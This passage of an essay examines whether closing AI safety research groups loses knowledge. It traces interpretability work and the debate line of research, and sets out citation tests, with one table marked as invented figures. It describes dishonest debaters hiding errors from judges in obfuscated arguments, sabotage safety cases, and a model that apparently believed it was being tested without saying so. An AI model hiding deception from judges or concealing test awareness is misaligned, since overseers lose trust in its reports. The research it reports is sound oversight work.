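Researchers also repeat the work of groups that are open and easy to contact. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a case in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Two communities studied language models in similar ways but hardly spoke for some years.

The older community came from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its members were analysing the insides of language models by 2016, and they started a popular series of workshops in 2018. The newer community took the name mechanistic interpretability, a term the researcher Chris Olah coined at OpenAI. Olah's group first studied image models, where its approach was new. In 2021, after members of the group moved to Anthropic, they turned to language models, and many newcomers followed them.

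Some newcomers reinvented methods that the older community already had. One was probing, which means training a simple program to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Another was activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another and watches what changes. A popular guide for newcomers credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two other teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

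Nobody had closed the older community. Its members published at conferences the newcomers did not attend, while until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their work on forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. The reading lists in popular tutorials started with work from 2021 or 2022, so a student who followed them carefully would still have missed the earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community and had some reason to stress that it came first, but they also credited the newcomers with making the subject popular.

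An investigator should compare duplication after a closure with duplication between groups that stayed open. This isn't yet possible in alignment research, because there appear to be no documented cases of somebody unknowingly repeating a closed group's work.

That zero is weak support for the redistribution view. The first of the recent closures was in April 2024, and a project that began a year later might only now be producing papers. People seldom publish failed experiments, so two groups can make the same mistake without any public record of it. Spotting a repeat also requires knowing both pieces of work. If a start-up is now retrying one of the research directions that MIRI abandoned in private, only people who saw the original could recognise it.

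A closing group could make the test much easier by writing one line about each unpublished result and each failure, then giving the list to a funder to keep sealed. A similar group that was staying open would do the same in the same month. Three years later, the funder would ask people working on the same subjects which of the listed things they had tried, and whether they had known about the earlier attempt. The second question is necessary because researchers sometimes repeat an old experiment deliberately, for example because AI models have improved, and that repetition doesn't show that knowledge was lost.

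If others had unknowingly repeated six of 50 items from the closed group and three of 50 from the open one, the closure might have caused the difference. But a difference that small could also be luck, so funders would need lists from many groups.

### Why a line of research stops

A line of research can stop for at least four reasons, only one of which is the loss of skill that people fear when a group closes.

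| Why the work stopped | What an investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the skill any more | New teams have money and interest, but fail or take far longer than the old team did |
| The money ran out | Former members can still do the work, and start again when somebody pays them |
| People decided the idea had failed | Former members could get money for it but choose something else |
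| The whole field moved on | Groups that never closed drop the subject at about the same time |

MIRI's agent foundations work fits the second row fairly well, at least for Demski and Garrabrant, who resumed working on it together once Resolution could employ them. If they had lost their skill, Resolution's money alone would not have revived the programme.

The fourth row requires a comparison with groups that stayed open, such as Anthropic's interpretability team. For years the team's main aim was to understand completely how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team had substantially shifted its focus over the past year to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

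Lindsey gave several reasons. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models behaved badly, which often depends on learning what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey added that safety work needs interpretability to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

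The team is still at work, but it had already changed direction by December 2026, so papers that aimed at a complete understanding were going to become rarer in 2027. If Anthropic had dissolved the team that month, somebody would probably have said that the closure had destroyed irreplaceable expertise. Counting papers on the old subject would have made the closure look responsible for the decline.

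It would also have missed skills that people were applying to something new. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a way to turn a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One AI model describes the activity, a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, and training rewards both for accurate reconstructions. The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Several of them had spent years on interpretability, and they kept that experience when their subject changed.

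Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a shift similar to Anthropic's. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others published on 1 December 2025, describes how the team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly. Two large teams turned away from the same goal within about a year and neither has closed, so a smaller group's closure is a poor explanation for a decline in work on the subject.

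A closure can itself cause a shift across the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that work from Anthropic often sets the topic for other interpretability researchers, as when promising results with sparse autoencoders led to a flurry of similar papers. If a group with that much influence shut down, others might drop its subject because nobody was leading the work. The order of events helps to separate the two explanations, since a decline that was already under way at other groups a year before the closure probably has another cause.

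The third reason for a stall, a judgement that the idea had failed, can persist long after anyone has checked it. Early interpretability researchers studied individual neurons in an image model and found some that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and turned to methods that first try to separate them.

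In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people, himself included, misread this evidence. He attributes the trouble mostly to design flaws in that early model and to weak tools. He reports that in models with a better design but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, whereas almost none were in the original. He offers this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers neglected a productive approach for years while the people who knew how to pursue it were still in the field.

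The simplest way to tell these reasons apart is to ask former members. A funder could ask each of them, "If somebody offered you two years' pay to continue this work, would you take it, and could you do it?" Two yeses suggest that only money is missing. Somebody who could do it but would rather not has probably lost faith in the idea. If everyone wants to continue but nobody remembers how the experiments worked, skill has been lost. People may overstate what they can still do to get the money, so the funder should ask for a small demonstration first.

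### Tracing AI safety via debate

Following one idea from paper to paper can show what happened when its researchers separated. AI safety via debate is a good example because its history is fairly easy to follow. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three were at OpenAI.

Debate is meant to let people supervise an AI system on questions too complicated to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. In theory, a judge who could check only short proofs could settle far harder questions by listening to two perfect debaters.

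In a first experiment, the agents argued about pictures of handwritten digits by each revealing a few pixels to a simple image classifier. When the classifier saw six pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time without a debate and 88.9 percent of the time when the agents chose the pixels. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

Other people took up the idea quickly. In 2019 one researcher showed how to train an image classifier through debate, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which also modeled mathematically when honesty wins. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious obstacle, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

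A long argument can contain a mistake that neither debater can find. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. To support the claim, it divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and says that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows the number is not prime, because a quick mathematical test can show this without revealing the factors, but it does not know which range contains one. If it has to challenge a single range, it has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing correctly, and the judge will probably find nothing wrong.

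The judge cannot reject every long argument that the other side says must contain a mistake, because many true conclusions also need long arguments, and a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about those. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the problem is hard to avoid. An AI system may be able to follow a short line of reasoning that would be far too long to write out if every step had to be simple enough for a person to check. The debaters therefore have to break the question into smaller ones and examine only a few of them, so a dishonest debater can hide the mistake among the rest.

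By then the first three researchers no longer all worked together. Irving gave feedback on drafts of the 2020 post but was not one of its two main researchers. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced Barnes as a researcher at OpenAI in April 2021, so the company still employed someone who knew the work well. At Anthropic, debate became part of another research programme. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman called that programme a fork of the older ideas and credited Irving, Christiano, Amodei and Barnes, among others.

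In November 2023, Irving was at Google DeepMind, where Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) fixed a different weakness of the original scheme in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The 2018 theory assumed that an honest debater could do an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In the new version, an honest debater can win with far less computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. The new version also works for AI systems whose answers are partly random.

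Two papers followed in 2025. In May, Marie Davidsen Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving, set out how a company might use debate to argue that an AI research assistant would not sabotage its work. Their argument needs four things to be true:

- The assistant has become good at debating.
- Being good at debating means being mostly honest.
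- The assistant stays about as honest once it is in use.
- Its users can tolerate some errors.

The obfuscated arguments problem threatens the second, because a system could win debates with arguments whose mistakes nobody can find.

In June, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed that problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their version, the honest debater can give a probability for each part of an argument instead of pointing to the faulty part. For the large number, it could say that each of the 100 ranges has a 99 percent chance of containing no factor, which fits its belief that one of the 100 claims is wrong. The method works only under certain assumptions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites this paper, those of 2018 and 2023, and a post that Barnes and Christiano wrote before their 2020 update, so this line of research had continued unbroken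 to February 2026. In October, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raised the separate problem that judges have biases.

| Date | Work | Known employers | Gap in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Irving and colleagues | All three at OpenAI | What they tried and did not publish |
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | Barnes at OpenAI, as of April 2021 | The acknowledgements name six other helpers but not their employers |
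| November 2023 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | All three at Google DeepMind | What happened to the theory in the three years since 2020 |
| May 2025 | Buhl and three others | UK AI Security Institute; two also had posts elsewhere | How much they relied on unpublished advice |

The researchers dispersed, but OpenAI did not formally close a debate team. They left at different times, and at least some had good jobs to go to. A sudden closure would probably harm a line of research more than these departures did.

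The trace gives qualified support to the redistribution view. Research on debate continued after it lost its original institution, and people at other institutions made progress on its main obstacle. But much of the theory involved one person, Irving, who co-wrote the papers of 2018, 2023 and 2025 and commented on the work of 2020. We can't tell from the trace whether others would have solved the same problems from the published papers if he had left the field in 2019, or whether the theory would have stalled at that obstacle.

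Most of the others stayed in AI safety but moved to different subjects. Barnes founded METR. William Saunders, who built the software for the 2020 debates, is listed as a METR researcher in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, whom Barnes and Christiano thanked for conversations or comments on drafts, were all at Anthropic by May 2026, where they co-authored a paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on turning a model's activity into text. Christiano's research continues at the Alignment Research Center, according to *PSA*, an informal list of groups that work on alignment. Counting only who remained in the field would therefore show almost no loss and miss the large drop in people working on debate.

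The three-year gap between the 2020 post and the Google DeepMind paper is also hard to explain. The researchers might have lost momentum when they separated, or the problem might have been difficult. Some of them may have made progress without publishing it. Anyone doing a longer trace would include their experiments as well as the theory, and would ask them what they were doing during those years.

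Using debate as the example also introduces survivorship bias. Research on debate is easy to trace because it survived and people kept citing it, so it is weak evidence of how often such lines survive. To avoid this bias, an investigator should list all of a group's research lines on the day it closes and follow each one, including those that nobody mentions again.

### Comparing citations before and after a closure

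Citations allow a more precise test because anyone can count them each year. If closures redistribute knowledge, a closed team's papers should still be cited about as often as similar papers from groups that are still operating. If closures destroy knowledge, the closed team's papers should be cited less often, especially if they are hard to use without the team's help.

This example of a difference-in-differences comparison uses invented numbers. The matched papers come from groups that stayed open, and are similar in age and subject to the closed team's papers.

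| Invented figures | Citations per paper per year before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed team's papers | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Matched papers | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Papers usually attract fewer citations as they age, and the matched papers fell from 10 citations a year to 9. Had the closed team stayed open, its papers would have been expected to fall to 9 as well, but they fell to 7. The estimated effect of the closure is therefore 2 citations a year, or 22 percent of the 9 expected. Without the matched papers, an investigator would have estimated a loss of 3 citations a year, or 30 percent. For disk drive patents, the comparable fall after a company left the industry was about 9 percent.

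The calculation assumes that the closure did not affect the matched papers, which is doubtful in a small field. Suppose both sets would have fallen to 8 citations per paper if the team had stayed open. After the closure, some readers cite the matched papers instead, which moves one citation per paper from the first set to the second. The results are again 7 and 9, and the estimated loss is 2. But the closed team's papers have lost only one citation each, and the field's citation total is unchanged. To detect this, an investigator would need a second comparison with papers on subjects too distant to benefit.

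Other errors are easier to avoid. The investigator should exclude a team's citations of its own work, as the disk drive study did. The investigator should also leave out matched papers from any group that hired the closed team's members. If the team had been shrinking for years, the comparison should start when the decline began.

Even in a careful study, adding more papers from the same group would provide little new evidence, because they all share the group's reputation, its subject and the circumstances of its closure. If a scandal makes people reluctant to cite an institute, all of its papers will be cited less.

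Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent papers a sample is equivalent to. For *N* papers in total, with *m* from each group, that number is about *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the variation that papers from the same group have in common. If six closed groups had 50 papers each and *ρ* were 0.2, the 300 papers would be equivalent to about 28 independent ones. With 1,000 papers from each group, the 6,000 would be equivalent to only about 30. Adding more papers from the same six groups could not raise the number above 30, but studying twelve closures would double that limit.

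A cruder calculation counts only whether each closed group did better or worse than its match. If closures had no effect, either result would be equally likely. All six closed groups would then do worse by luck only once in 64 times, so that result would be fairly convincing. But at least five would do worse by luck about 11 percent of the time, so five out of six would be less convincing.

The real cases since 2024 provide weaker evidence than this. OpenAI denies that it closed one of the six groups, and Mission Alignment did little research, which leaves four. Even if all four did worse than their matches, luck alone would produce that result about 6 percent of the time. Two of the four belonged to OpenAI, so they also shared its publication rules.

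### Interviews, censuses and questions for successors

Some easier measures would give better evidence about individual closures than citations can. The first is an exit interview, which works best while people still remember the details. An interviewer could ask each member which methods failed and why, which of those are worth trying again, and who else knows about them. This would take about a day for a team of six. If the answers are confidential, the employer could keep the record and agree on a date for releasing part of it.

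Public farewell posts help an investigator trace people and understand their motives. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that competition pushes AI companies to invest too little in safety, and said he would soon join METR. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) looked back on almost seven years at the funder and described his next job. But such posts are unlikely to record why a particular experiment failed, because people write them for a general audience and sometimes with their employers in mind. Carlsmith showed his to the communications staff of both organisations before he published it, although he spoke only for himself.

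The second measure is a census of former members one year and three years after the closure. It should start from a complete staff list, which would have settled how many people belonged to Superalignment. For each person, the census would record whether they still work in AI safety, whether they work on the same subject, and which former colleagues they work with. The example of the debate researchers shows that these are separate questions.

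Taking the census twice is better than taking it once because careers take time to settle. A census of MIRI's agent foundations team in June 2025 would have missed the group that formed at Resolution a year later. But by the third year some people will have moved twice and forgotten why, and the first census can record their reasons while they still remember them.

The last measure is what successors had to work out for themselves. A researcher who takes over a closed group's subject could log each problem that delayed her for more than a few days and how long it took to solve. Researchers who take up the subject of a group that is still open should keep the same log for comparison, since every newcomer has to work some things out alone.

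Her log alone cannot show how much the closure set her back, because she does not know what the old group knew. A former member would have to read it. If he recognises a problem that took her three weeks and can explain the answer in a few minutes, she lost those three weeks because the two of them were not in contact. If he never knew the answer either, the closure did not set her back on that problem.
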